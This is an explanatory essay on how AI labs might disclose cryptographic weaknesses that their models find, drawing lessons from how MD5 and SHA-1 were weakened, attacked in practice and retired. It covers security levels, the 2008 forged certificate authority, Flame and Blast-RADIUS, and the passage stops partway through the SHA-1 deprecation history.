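# How AI labs should handle the cryptographic attacks their models discover: lessons from MD5 and SHA-1

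## What it means to break an algorithm, and who must respond

Cryptography keeps data secret and shows where it came from. Web traffic, payments, software updates and industrial machinery depend on it. Specialists have always searched it for flaws, and AI models now find them too. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) posted a joint statement with OpenAI, another American AI company, saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, withheld their methods, and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices had said that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Attackers would like to have the companies' findings and defenders may need them, so someone must decide who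 learns what, and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty as warning people without causing panic or helping adversaries. How hard that is depends on what sort of flaw the companies have found and who would have to repair it.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the two parties share one secret key. The most widely used symmetric algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Symmetric encryption is fast, but two computers that have never been in contact need a way to agree on the key. Public-key cryptography provides one. Each party has a public key and a related private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The main families in use are RSA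 and elliptic-curve cryptography. According to *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, senders often use public-key encryption only for small pieces of data and a symmetric algorithm for the rest. The small piece is commonly the shared key. An attacker who breaks the public-key step can therefore read the whole conversation, however strong the symmetric algorithm is.

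A digital signature uses the key pair in the other direction. The sender signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Signing software usually runs the file through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint. Since there are far more possible files than fingerprints, some different files must share a fingerprint, which is called a collision. A hash function is safe for signatures only as long as nobody can find a collision, because a signature on one of the two files is equally valid on the other. The most useful kind for a forger is a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker freely picks the two different beginnings, so that one file can look harmless and the other can carry a false identity. Researchers have found collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1.

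A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. When a browser opens a bank's page, it checks the authority's signature on the certificate, checks that the site holds the matching private key, agrees on a shared key with the site, and encrypts everything after that. Anyone who could forge the authority's signature could impersonate the bank.

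The same few algorithms are used in many places. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, calls and chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids. The Bank for International Settlements notes that most payment systems rely on public-key cryptography and must keep their data confidential for a long time. Phones and computers accept a software update only if the maker's signature on it is valid, so an attacker who could forge that signature could install almost anything. Industrial equipment uses less cryptography than offices do, but CISA describes uses where failure would be serious: securing remote access to plants, checking firmware when a machine starts, and authenticating commands between devices. An attacker who defeated these protections could send false commands, hide a machine's real behaviour from its supervisors,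 and in some cases wreck equipment or endanger people.

### Security levels

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the work the best known attack needs. They call this its security level, and the US standards institute, NIST, calls it *security strength*. An algorithm has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, a computer would need about 585 years for the first figure and less than five minutes for the second. Real operations usually take longer than a billionth of a second, so these times are only a guide, but the ratio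 between them (about 67 million) is the same at any speed.

A key often has many more bits than its security level. RSA keys are long because there are much faster ways to attack RSA than trying every key. For hash functions, the security level against collisions is at most half the length of the hash. SHA-1 produces 160-bit hashes, but an attacker who computes about 2^80 of them has a fair chance of finding two that match, because they form about 2^159 pairs. The security levels in the table come from *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST white paper (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online table of NIST's figures. The times assume an attacker with a million machines, each performing a billion operations a second.

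| Security level | Algorithms | Time for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | DES, the US encryption standard of 1977 | 72 seconds |
| 80 bits | RSA with 1024-bit keys; SHA-1 against collisions, as designed | 38 years |
| 112 bits | RSA with 2048-bit keys | 165 billion years |
| 128 bits | RSA with 3072-bit keys; AES with 128-bit keys; 256-bit elliptic curves | 11 million billion years |

NIST no longer considers 80 bits of security enough. Each of these figures is based on the best published attack, not on a proof, so a better attack immediately lowers it for every user of the algorithm.

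### Broken on paper and broken in practice

Specialists call an algorithm broken once someone describes an attack that takes less computation than the algorithm's designers claimed, even if nobody has the computing power to run it. Newspaper readers will take the word to mean that criminals can read their messages. Researchers broke SHA-1 in the specialists' sense in 2005, when they showed that it gave less than 80 bits of collision resistance, but practical collisions came later.

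An attack endangers users only if it works on the algorithm as people actually use it and someone has the resources to carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on AES meets neither condition. AES with a 128-bit key repeats its scrambling step for ten rounds, and the attack applies to a version weakened to seven. It also builds on earlier work that assumes the attacker can have 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the victim's key. At the speed assumed in the table, collecting them would take over a billion years. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but Anthropic still calls it "completely impractical". The model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, but it endangers no one because the standard requires all 24. The attack on HAWK applies to the full design, though at the larger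 key sizes it still requires far too much computation to carry out.

Theoretical attacks matter because they tend to become easier to carry out as researchers improve them and computing gets cheaper. This gradual progress often gives defenders their warning. Barker and colleagues write that algorithms rarely fail without notice, and the history of older ciphers supports them. One exception is SIKE, a candidate for an earlier round of US standards, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. The historical pattern also comes from a period when a small number of people did this work. The model found its attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

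Theoretical attacks are also harder to verify. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a small key and see whether it succeeds, but the AES attack, which the model found in a week, took two researchers nearly a month to check. A lab may therefore have a result that would be alarming if true but that it cannot confirm without telling outside experts.

### No vendor and no patch

An implementation bug is a mistake in one program's code. Before it attacked the algorithms themselves, Claude Mythos Preview had found such bugs in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared collections of code that other programs use for encryption. The mathematics was sound, but the programmers had applied it wrongly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) sets out the routine for these cases, in which the finder reports the bug to the vendor, directly or through a coordinator, and commonly allows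 a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix before the details become public. The vendor repairs its code, users install the update, and programs that implement the same algorithm correctly need no change.

A design weakness is a flaw in the mathematics of the algorithm, so every correct implementation has it. There is no single vendor to report it to, and no patch can fix the code, because the code does exactly what the standard requires. Sometimes a longer key is enough, but many devices have a fixed key size, and in HAWK's case doubling the key would remove many of the reasons for choosing the scheme. Where a longer key won't work, users have to replace the algorithm together, because two computers can communicate only if both support the same one. An operator who drops the old algorithm early loses contact with everyone who has not yet added the new one.

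Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, which they can decrypt once an attack becomes affordable. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*). For medical records or diplomatic cables, the damage from a future attack therefore begins on the day they are recorded. Keeping the attack secret can delay decryption, but adversaries will still have the recordings.

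Once attackers can forge signatures, a genuine signature from ten years ago looks the same as one forged yesterday and backdated, unless an independent record shows that the old one existed at the time. Collisions do less harm to old documents because the attacker has to prepare both files in advance. A signature that an honest party put on an honest file before anyone could produce collisions therefore remains valid.

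### Who has to act

Standards bodies usually have to move first. NIST approves algorithms for US government use, and the Internet Engineering Task Force writes the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. These bodies decide which algorithms products must support, but they cannot change anyone's equipment. They also issue deprecations, which are official notices that an algorithm should no longer be used, usually with a later date after which it is forbidden. NIST, for example, has drafted a schedule for retiring SHA-1.

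Software maintainers implement standards in code. Many programs get their cryptography from a few libraries, such as OpenSSL, so one release can make a new algorithm widely available. Removing the old algorithm is harder because some users will no longer be able to connect.

Certificate authorities control which algorithms they sign with. Their own certificates may have to last for decades. Barker and colleagues explain that when software stops accepting a signature algorithm, it immediately rejects every certificate signed with it, so the authorities must replace all those certificates first. Browser makers can apply pressure most directly, by warning visitors when a site uses a forbidden algorithm or by refusing the connection, and site owners notice both. Even so, browsers kept supporting the weak cipher RC4 until one engineer, Andrei Popov, led an effort to end its use.

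Device makers have to choose algorithms years ahead, because nobody can rewrite the functions built into an ordinary chip, and the code that checks signatures at startup is often just as permanent. If the algorithm fails during the device's life, the owner has to replace the hardware.

The operators come last: banks, hospitals, utilities, and anyone else who runs a server. They choose the settings, install the updates and buy the new equipment, and many do not know where all their cryptography is. BIS's *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (2025) calls for an inventory as a foundation and cautions banks against treating the change as a simple swap of algorithms. Industrial operators are likely to be among the last to finish. Some must repeat extensive safety tests after each software update, and CISA mentions nuclear plants that may have to keep decades-old systems because only those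 have passed validation.

An AI lab that finds a design weakness in an algorithm can replace that algorithm only in its own systems. But it may not have to brief millions of operators before useful progress can begin. An assessment for CISA (2023) of the functions the country depends on found that several of them enable most of the others to switch to new cryptography, so success in those functions would remove much of the risk for most users. It also identified industrial control systems as an area of concentrated vulnerability, because their hardware is slow to replace and widely scattered.

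### Four situations

How much these groups can do with a warning depends on where the algorithm stands when the weakness comes to light.

1. The algorithm is not yet in use. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition whose purpose is to find such flaws early. Anthropic told its designers in June 2026 and published in July, and no production software had to change.
2. The algorithm is in use but already deprecated. SHA-1 and RSA with 1024-bit keys belong here. NIST raised its minimum RSA key to 2048 bits in 2013 and wants SHA-1 gone by the end of 2030. Operators have had their notice, and a new attack mostly affects those who ignored it or whose equipment could not change.
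3. The algorithm is in use and a standard replacement exists. RSA with 2048-bit keys and elliptic curves are in this position. Their successors belong to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, among them ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Defenders know what to install, and the difficulty is time.
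4. The algorithm is in use and no standard replacement exists. DES came close to this in the 1990s, when its 56-bit key had become too short and its successor was not ready. In 1999 NIST brought in Triple DES, which applies DES repeatedly with two or three keys, as a stopgap until it could standardise AES in 2001.

In their December statement, the companies recommend the post-quantum standards as the remedy, which places their findings in the third situation. A warning there can be useful without any detail of the attack, because operators can move to the new standard without knowing why they need to. If there were no replacement, operators could do little in response to the same warning beyond disconnecting systems or adding other protections around them, and the designers of a successor could hardly begin without knowing what had gone wrong with the old algorithm.

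## MD5: public warnings, slow replacement and a real attack

Defenders were slow to replace MD5 as it weakened, even though an alternative was already available. NIST proposed SHA-1 in 1995, and by the end of 1996 specialists were recommending it over MD5. Twelve years later, researchers were able to forge a certificate authority because several real ones still signed with MD5. In 2012 investigators found espionage software that used a similar forgery to infect Windows computers.

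### The first warnings, 1992 to 1996

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, published MD5 in April 1992 for use in digital signatures. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2^64 operations, the most that a 128-bit hash like MD5 can require. The attacker assumed in the table of security levels has a million machines and would need about five hours for that, but nobody had such machines in 1992. Rivest had made MD5 slower and more cautious than its predecessor, MD4, which he thought people were adopting faster than the existing reviews justified. He added that MD5 was also new and needed more analysis.

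In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a weakness in MD5's compression function, the component that MD5 applies to each block of a file in turn. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin produced collisions in that component in about ten hours on a PC. Neither result gave a collision for MD5 as a whole. Robshaw (1996) explained the difference to product developers in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, written for RSA Laboratories, a division of the company for which Rivest had developed MD5. He wrote that nobody could extend the 1993 weakness to the full algorithm, but that developers could not count on the same being true of Dobbertin's work and should expect full collisions, perhaps soon.

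He advised against using MD5 in new products that needed collision resistance. Existing products should move to SHA-1 or a similar function "when practical and convenient", and could probably wait for the vendor's normal release cycle. If the change was difficult, the vendor should check whether the product needed collision resistance at all. Existing MD5 signatures were not at risk. Developers were giving each other similar advice. That September, Freed (1996) had told a programmer on the pem-dev mailing list that new applications should no longer specify MD5, and the programmer agreed to switch.

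Robshaw's prediction came true eight years later. But his advice set no date and left each vendor to decide what was convenient. RSA stopped using MD5 in its own certificate authorities around the end of the 1990s, its product manager Sam Curry told MIT Technology Review (*Weakened Algorithm Threatens Trust Online*, 2009). Firms that waited saved themselves the trouble of changing and suffered no visible harm for years.

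### From a collision to a false identity, 2004 to 2007

In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first collisions for the full MD5 algorithm at a conference in Santa Barbara, and published their method the following year. The two colliding files differed only in a short stretch of random-looking data, so it was not obvious how a forger could use them. In *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, Schneier (2004) told users that the news was important "but not particularly worrisome" and that nobody would break digital signatures with these techniques any time soon. He also quoted an NSA saying that attacks always get better and never get worse. That December the security researcher Dan Kaminsky published an early way of exploiting the collisions in *MD5 to be considered harmful someday*.

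In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang made two different certificates that shared one valid signature. Both named the same holder, so they were of little use to a criminal. In 2007 Marc Stevens developed chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 in his master's thesis at Eindhoven, and with Lenstra and de Weger he used them to make a pair of certificates for two different identities. It was still unclear whether anyone could do this to a real certificate authority, which decides part of each certificate's contents.

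By then, careful readers of the literature knew that MD5 signatures could not be trusted. Certificate authorities could have switched to SHA-1 without cutting anyone off, because all browsers already supported it. Moving to something stronger than SHA-1 would have been much harder. In *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* (2008), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin allows one year from 2004 to plan the switch from MD5 and another to carry it out. In his view, people simply reacted too slowly.

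### The forged authority of 2008

Most certificate authorities had stopped using MD5 by 2008. In July of that year, seven researchers from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, including Stevens, set out to test whether the 2007 technique would work against an authority that still used MD5. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) write in *MD5 considered harmful today* that the remaining authorities had ignored every earlier warning, so a practical attack seemed the appropriate way to demonstrate the risk.

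They first collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web over a week. About 30,000 came from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted, and about 9,000 of those relied on MD5. Six authorities had used MD5 that year, but one of them, RapidSSL, had issued 97 percent of the 9,000. Rescorla (2008), in a mailing-list post also titled *MD5 considered harmful today*, pointed out that RapidSSL and three of the other five were brands of a single company, VeriSign, and that a fourth probably was too. By the end, then, the continued use of MD5 in certificates was mostly due to one company that hadn't finished replacing it.

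The researchers bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL and used an MD5 collision to transfer its signature to a second certificate that RapidSSL had never seen. This second certificate made its holder a certificate authority, and every common browser would have accepted any certificate it signed. The holder could therefore have impersonated any bank or shop on the web, and browsers would still have shown the padlock. Customers of careful authorities were just as exposed. Firefox trusted all 135 of its built-in authority certificates equally, so everyone's protection depended on the weakest one. Users could do nothing about this, and website owners could do little more than press their suppliers.

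The researchers ran the computation on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each attempt took a day or two, and the team succeeded on its fourth weekend of trying, at the start of November. They spent $657 on certificates. In their talk, *MD5 Considered Harmful Today*, they estimated that renting the same computing power from Amazon would cost about $20,000, and that with improvements an attacker could do it in a day for $2,000. Expertise was harder to obtain than money. The work took a few months and relied on two years of accumulated knowledge, and the team thought even experienced specialists would need at least a month to repeat it.

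As a precaution, the researchers dated the false authority's certificate to August 2004, the month of Wang's announcement, so that any computer with a correct clock would treat it as expired. They also kept its private key secret. Without the false date, the certificate would have been dangerous, because browsers of the time had no easy way to check whether it had been revoked.

### Whom the researchers told, and what they held back

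The team briefed Microsoft and Mozilla, the makers of Internet Explorer and Firefox, before the public talk, but only under non-disclosure agreements. In a press report quoted in Bellovin's article, David Molnar, one of the researchers, explained that if word got out, somebody might use legal pressure to suppress the talk. The team had taken advice from lawyers at three of its institutions and thanked two more from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. VeriSign's Tim Callan later said that the company would not have used legal means to prevent disclosure, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*, but the researchers couldn't have known that. Bellovin thought their caution was reasonable because other researchers had faced legal pressure, and he warned that if honest people become afraid to look for flaws, only criminals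 will do it.

Accounts differ on how much VeriSign knew. According to the slides from the talk, the researchers had spoken to the affected authorities, which would switch "very, very soon". VeriSign complained that it seemed to be the only party nobody had briefed. Molnar said that Microsoft had warned VeriSign to stop using MD5. If all three accounts are true, VeriSign was probably given this warning but not the evidence behind it. RapidSSL kept signing certificates with MD5 until the day of the talk.

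On December 30, 2008, the team presented the attack in Berlin. It also published a long description and both certificates, so that anyone could check that the signatures matched, but it withheld the improvements that had made the attack practical. The team released those in a scientific paper on March 11, 2009, and the software followed on June 16. By then, the researchers wrote, the major certificate authorities had not used MD5 for almost half a year. The secrecy gave limited protection, because the general theory had been public since May 2007, but it still helped in the first days. *Mozilla, Microsoft Move to Nix Web Security Flaw* reported that Microsoft told its customers their risk had not risen significantly, because attackers would need the unpublished part.

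VeriSign moved RapidSSL to SHA-1 within six hours of the talk, according to MIT Technology Review, or within four, according to IT World Canada. It also offered to replace any customer's MD5 certificate for free. Callan said the company had been working on the change since it acquired RapidSSL in 2006, and had gone slowly to avoid disrupting its partners, some of whom might otherwise have turned to less secure alternatives. That worry is reasonable in general, but it doesn't apply well to a change that took a few hours and that browsers already supported.

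The quick response also makes the demonstration look more decisive than it may have been. VeriSign said its existing plan would have ended the last use of MD5 in customers' certificates by the end of January 2009. If it had kept to that plan, the demonstration ended that use only one month early. Nobody can check whether it would have, and since VeriSign had already taken two years, it might well have taken longer. Callan still maintained afterwards that MD5 was "not a failed algorithm". Paul Kocher, who helped design the protocol that secures web connections, said it was incompetent to keep using a broken algorithm.

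### The advice of 2011 and the discovery of Flame

In January 2009 the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told software developers, authorities and website owners to avoid MD5 "in any capacity". The internet standards community distinguished between uses of MD5. Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, declared it no longer acceptable for digital signatures, fifteen years after Robshaw advised against it for new ones. They saw less urgency for other uses, such as HMAC-MD5, which combines MD5 with a shared secret key to authenticate messages. The known attacks did not seem to cause a practical problem for HMAC-MD5, so removing it from old protocols was "not urgent", though new ones should avoid it. They also asked the designers of every protocol that used MD5 to state what security they expected from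 it.

In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, advanced espionage software aimed at targets in the Middle East. Flame spread to Windows machines disguised as a Microsoft security update, with a signature that the machines accepted as genuine. Its makers had obtained the signature through a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, the same kind of attack the researchers in Berlin had used.

Stevens, by now at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, examined the signature with forensic software he had written for the purpose. CWI announced that the malware contained an entirely new variant, not Stevens's own attack, which had been public since June 2009 and which he had assumed Flame's makers used. Stevens concluded that world-class cryptanalysts had worked on the variant's design. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack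 used in the Flame super-malware*, later confirmed that it differed from every collision attack in the public literature. Sotirov, in *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, estimated that the attack was probably 10 to 100 times more demanding than the one on RapidSSL, and asked whether its makers had a much faster method or just more computers.

At least one group had therefore matched the published state of the art in secret, and may well have been ahead of it. The 2008 researchers had thought it unlikely that anyone had already carried out their attack, but said there was no way to tell, because a certificate bought for this purpose looks innocent. It is unclear how much Flame's makers relied on open research. Stevens and his colleagues had published the idea of a chosen-prefix collision for MD5 in 2007, and a capable team could have started from there. Flame does show that the absence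 of known attacks was poor evidence of safety, since the public learned of this one only because somebody caught the malware.

Microsoft knew MD5 was weak. Since at least 2008, it had put great effort into moving its own new signatures to better hash functions, and it had urged VeriSign to do the same. Silicon UK's *Microsoft 'Oversight' Helped Flame Spread* reported that Stevens and his colleague Ronald Cramer had thought MD5 signatures ended completely on January 15, 2009. But Microsoft had missed one system, Terminal Server Licensing, which manages licences for customers who run Windows remotely. It kept issuing MD5 certificates, and Flame's makers turned one of them into a certificate that could sign software for recent versions of Windows. According to Softpedia's *Microsoft provides additional details of their research on the rogue certificates*, Microsoft responded with an emergency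 update and changed how the licensing system's certificates worked.

This system would not have appeared in the 2008 survey, which covered only certificates on public websites. A migration deadline is similarly limited to the systems that someone has listed. Microsoft had the knowledge, motive and staff to finish the migration, but it still left a gap that an attacker found first.

### A login protocol in 2024

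Network equipment uses the RADIUS protocol to ask a central server whether to let someone in. The protocol dates from 1991, when people used dial-up internet, and it still controls access to office Wi-Fi, private networks, routers and industrial control systems. The server's answers usually travel unencrypted, protected only by an ad hoc combination of MD5 and a shared secret. CWI's *Vulnerability demonstrated in RADIUS/UDP network protocol* notes that the RADIUS standard had hardly changed since 2004, when Wang's collisions appeared.

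*RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* (Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who can intercept this traffic can turn the server's refusal into an acceptance without knowing the secret. The flaw had been there for decades. According to Cloudflare's *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, the attacker can then take administrative control of a network device and the internet traffic that passes through it.

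The problem had stayed hidden because the attack took too long. A login attempt expires after a few minutes at most, and a chosen-prefix collision had previously taken about a day. The researchers reduced this to less than five minutes, according to *Blast-RADIUS*, the summary of a conference talk on the attack. The figures below come from Robshaw; Turner and Chen; Sotirov and colleagues; and that summary. The computers differ from row to row, so the figures give only a rough idea of the progress.

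| Year | Attack on MD5 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Collision in one component | About 10 hours on a PC |
| 2006 | Collision in the full algorithm | About a minute on a notebook |
| 2008 | Collision in the full algorithm | Under a second on a PC |
| 2008 | Chosen-prefix collision | One to two days on 200 games consoles |
| 2024 | Chosen-prefix collision | Under five minutes |

Advice not to replace MD5 outside signatures was sound only where the use did not depend on collision resistance, and somebody had to check that for each protocol. Robshaw had asked vendors to check in 1996, and Turner and Chen had asked designers in 2011. With RADIUS, either nobody checked or nobody acted on the result. The disclosure went more smoothly than in 2008. CERT, which coordinates such reports, worked with the many makers of RADIUS products before the details became public, and the researchers did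 not have to choose between warning a vendor and protecting their talk.

### Did the demonstrations help?

The Berlin researchers told their audience that "making the theoretical possible is sometimes the only way" to bring about change. With MD5, this was true of only some certificate authorities. RSA stopped using MD5 because of theoretical results alone, and so did most other authorities, long before the talk. Seven in ten of the trusted certificates in the 2008 survey did not use it. Published warnings were enough for organisations that read them and could change easily. But browsers trusted every authority equally, so their users' security depended on the authorities that had not changed. RapidSSL kept using MD5 despite four years of papers and a private recommendation from Microsoft, and stopped only after the Berlin talk.

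A demonstration seems to prompt action mainly from the organisation it embarrasses. VeriSign acted the same day because the false certificate carried a signature from its own brand and reporters were calling. Microsoft issued an advisory in response to the same talk, but no one there went on to examine the licensing system. No one repaired RADIUS until a later demonstration targeted it.

The opposing argument is that demonstrations help attackers. They certainly show attackers where to look and prove that the effort can succeed, which may be worth more to a well-funded team than the details. In their written account of the 2008 attack, Sotirov and colleagues conceded that if they could do it, others would be able to in the foreseeable future. Yet the makers of Flame, the one serious attack on record from these years, did not use the published method. That is weak evidence that publication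 is harmless, because they were skilled enough to do without help and many criminals may not be. Kocher thought at the time that ordinary users had little to fear from the attack because there were much easier ways to cheat them. For the same reason, criminals might have ignored the code even after its release.

Much of the conflict disappears when researchers release the proof of an attack separately from the method, as the team did in Berlin. VeriSign needed only the proof, while attackers without the team's expertise had to wait for the method until after the major authorities had switched from MD5. Releasing the software is harder to defend than giving the talk, because it depended on a judgement about who was still exposed. The researchers looked at the major certificate authorities and reasonably concluded that it was safe, but Microsoft's licensing system was still signing with MD5.

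## SHA-1: a planned retirement that took decades

Most of the authorities that gave up MD5 moved to SHA-1, and soon had to plan another move. In 2005 researchers showed how to find SHA-1 collisions with less work than its design was meant to require, though nobody produced one until 2017. A standard replacement existed throughout, but at the start of 2014 almost every certificate on the web still used SHA-1. Browser makers then got rid of nearly all of these certificates in three years. Other systems have taken much longer, and NIST does not plan to end the last approved uses until 2030.

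### A break that nobody could run

SHA-1 was a repaired version of SHA, a hash function that the NSA published in 1993. Two years later, the NSA changed the design because of a weakness that it refused to describe, according to Schneier in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*. Outside researchers then found weaknesses in the original version. Wang presented an attack in 1997, and Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux independently found the same approach a year later.

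At the 2004 conference where Wang and colleagues presented their MD5 collisions, researchers also announced a break of a weakened variant of SHA-1. NIST (2004) responded that the results did not call the full algorithm into question. It already planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because computers were getting faster. The replacement would be the SHA-2 family, which produces longer hashes and was already a federal standard. Early in 2005, William Burr, a NIST official, still saw little reason to expect a break soon.

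The break came that February. *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) estimated that finding a collision would take fewer than 2^69 hash computations. SHA-1 was designed to require 2^80, which is 2,048 times as many. With a million machines, the attacker assumed in the table of security levels would need about a week instead of 38 years. Nobody had a million such machines, so the researchers tested their techniques on a version of SHA-1 with 58 of its 80 steps and found collisions.

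Schneier estimated the resources needed for the full attack from two earlier projects. In 1999 a group had built a $250,000 machine that could search every DES key in 56 hours. Allowing for faster chips, he calculated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could find a SHA-1 collision in the same time. In 2002, 331,252 volunteers had finished a key search that took nearly five years. He estimated that a similar effort with 2005 computers would need almost forty years to find a collision. The attack was out of reach for criminals and volunteers, but a large government could have paid for it.

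Schneier advised migrating without panic, quoting Jon Callas of the encryption company PGP: "It's time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits." The researchers did not publish their full paper until August. Many cryptographers had read it privately by then, and Schneier did not think secrecy explained the delay.

### NIST's deadlines, 2006 to 2014

*New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (Schneier, 2005) reported further progress on the attack that August, and NIST held a workshop in the autumn to discuss what to do. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures "as soon as practical" and to use only SHA-2 for signatures after 2010. Agencies could keep SHA-1 for purposes that do not depend on collision resistance, such as authenticating messages with a shared key.

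NIST also ran a public competition for a new hash function. Schneier had called for one because every hash function in wide use followed the same general principles as MD4, so a successor to SHA-1 might have failed in the same way. The competition produced SHA-3, which NIST published in 2015. By then SHA-2 had held up well enough that NIST saw no need for anyone to switch to SHA-3.

The 2010 deadline slipped when NIST's *SP 800-131A* (2011) allowed agencies to keep signing with SHA-1 until the end of 2013 if they accepted the risk. The only reason it gave for the extra three years concerned RSA. In 2005 experts had expected RSA with 1024-bit keys to be in serious danger by 2010, but attacks had improved more slowly than they feared, and some common protocols still required keys of that length. SHA-1 got the same extension even though attacks on it had improved. NIST acknowledged those attacks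 but continued to count SHA-1 as having 80 bits of security "for the purpose of discussion". It warned, however, that signing certificates was a very high-risk use, in which agencies should avoid SHA-1 as far as possible.

NIST missed the new deadline too. Netcraft (2014), a British company that surveys the web, found that NIST's website had a SHA-1 certificate that VeriSign had issued on January 23, 2014, more than three weeks after the ban began. NIST replaced it after Netcraft published the finding, but a second NIST server kept its SHA-1 certificate. The US Navy, several bankruptcy courts and the federal health insurance site had also obtained new SHA-1 certificates that January. Nine years after the attack, more than 98 percent of certificates across the web used SHA-1.

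NIST's rules bind only federal agencies, and other organizations had little reason to switch first. Switching to SHA-2 did not protect a site, because browsers still accepted SHA-1 certificates and an attacker could have forged one in the site's name. The site could also lose visitors, because people using Windows XP could not have connected unless they had installed a 2008 update that added support for the most common SHA-2 function. When certificate authorities stopped using MD5, every browser already supported its replacement, SHA-1.

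### Browser makers set a date

In November 2013, a year and a half after investigators discovered Flame, Microsoft (2013) barred the certificate authorities that Windows trusted from issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites or software after January 1, 2016. Windows would stop accepting such certificates a year after that date. Peteroy (2013), in *Security Advisory 2880823*, justified the decision by comparing SHA-1's history with MD5's. MD5 had gone from a weakness in one component to a forged certificate authority in sixteen years, and SHA-1 seemed to be on a similar path. By 2012 the best estimate for an ordinary SHA-1 collision had fallen to 2^61 computations, though a chosen-prefix collision, the kind that Flame had used, still required about 2^77.

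Netcraft expected this announcement to force the change that NIST's ban had not, although it thought three years might be generous. Certificate authorities had been able to ignore advice to federal agencies, but nobody would buy certificates that Windows rejected. Most site owners would have to renew their certificates within that time anyway, but the owners of about 256,000 certificates that ran past the start of 2017 would have to replace them early.

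Google followed in September 2014 with warnings that began long before the cutoff. Its engineers Palmer and Sleevi wanted the web to leave SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Google will start gradually sunsetting SHA-1*. They also wanted to avoid repeating the disruption from when Chrome dropped MD5, when schools, small businesses and larger companies discovered that their filtering software still relied on it and had to find updates in a hurry.

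Chrome therefore based its warnings on a certificate's expiry date. Google (2014) described the first step, and SecurityWeek reported the next one.

| Chrome version | Certificate expires June to December 2016 | Certificate expires in 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|
| 39, late 2014 | No warning | Padlock with a yellow triangle |
| 40, around the new year | Padlock with a yellow triangle | No padlock |
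| 41, early 2015 | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Marked as insecure |

The site kept working at every stage, but its customers could see that something was wrong. Warnings appeared first on sites whose certificates expired after the cutoff, and owners could remove the warning by replacing the certificate. Owners who planned to renew in 2015 saw no warning. The schedule also changed which certificates people bought, because a new three-year SHA-1 certificate would have triggered a warning within months.

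Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Its first rules, in 2011, told authorities to move away from SHA-1, as The Next Web noted, but set no deadline. In October 2014 the members voted to forbid new SHA-1 certificates from January 1, 2016, the date Microsoft had chosen. From then on, an authority that complied did not have to fear losing customers to one that still sold SHA-1 certificates.

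### An extension fails and payment companies get exceptions

In October 2015, less than three months before the deadline, Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 because some large customers were not ready. That same month, Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin published a collision in SHA-1's compression function. They estimated that anyone could obtain a collision for the whole algorithm by renting computers for $75,000 to $120,000, and they urged the forum to reject the extension. Earlier estimates had put the cost at $2.77 million in 2012 and $700,000 in 2015. Symantec withdrew its proposal.

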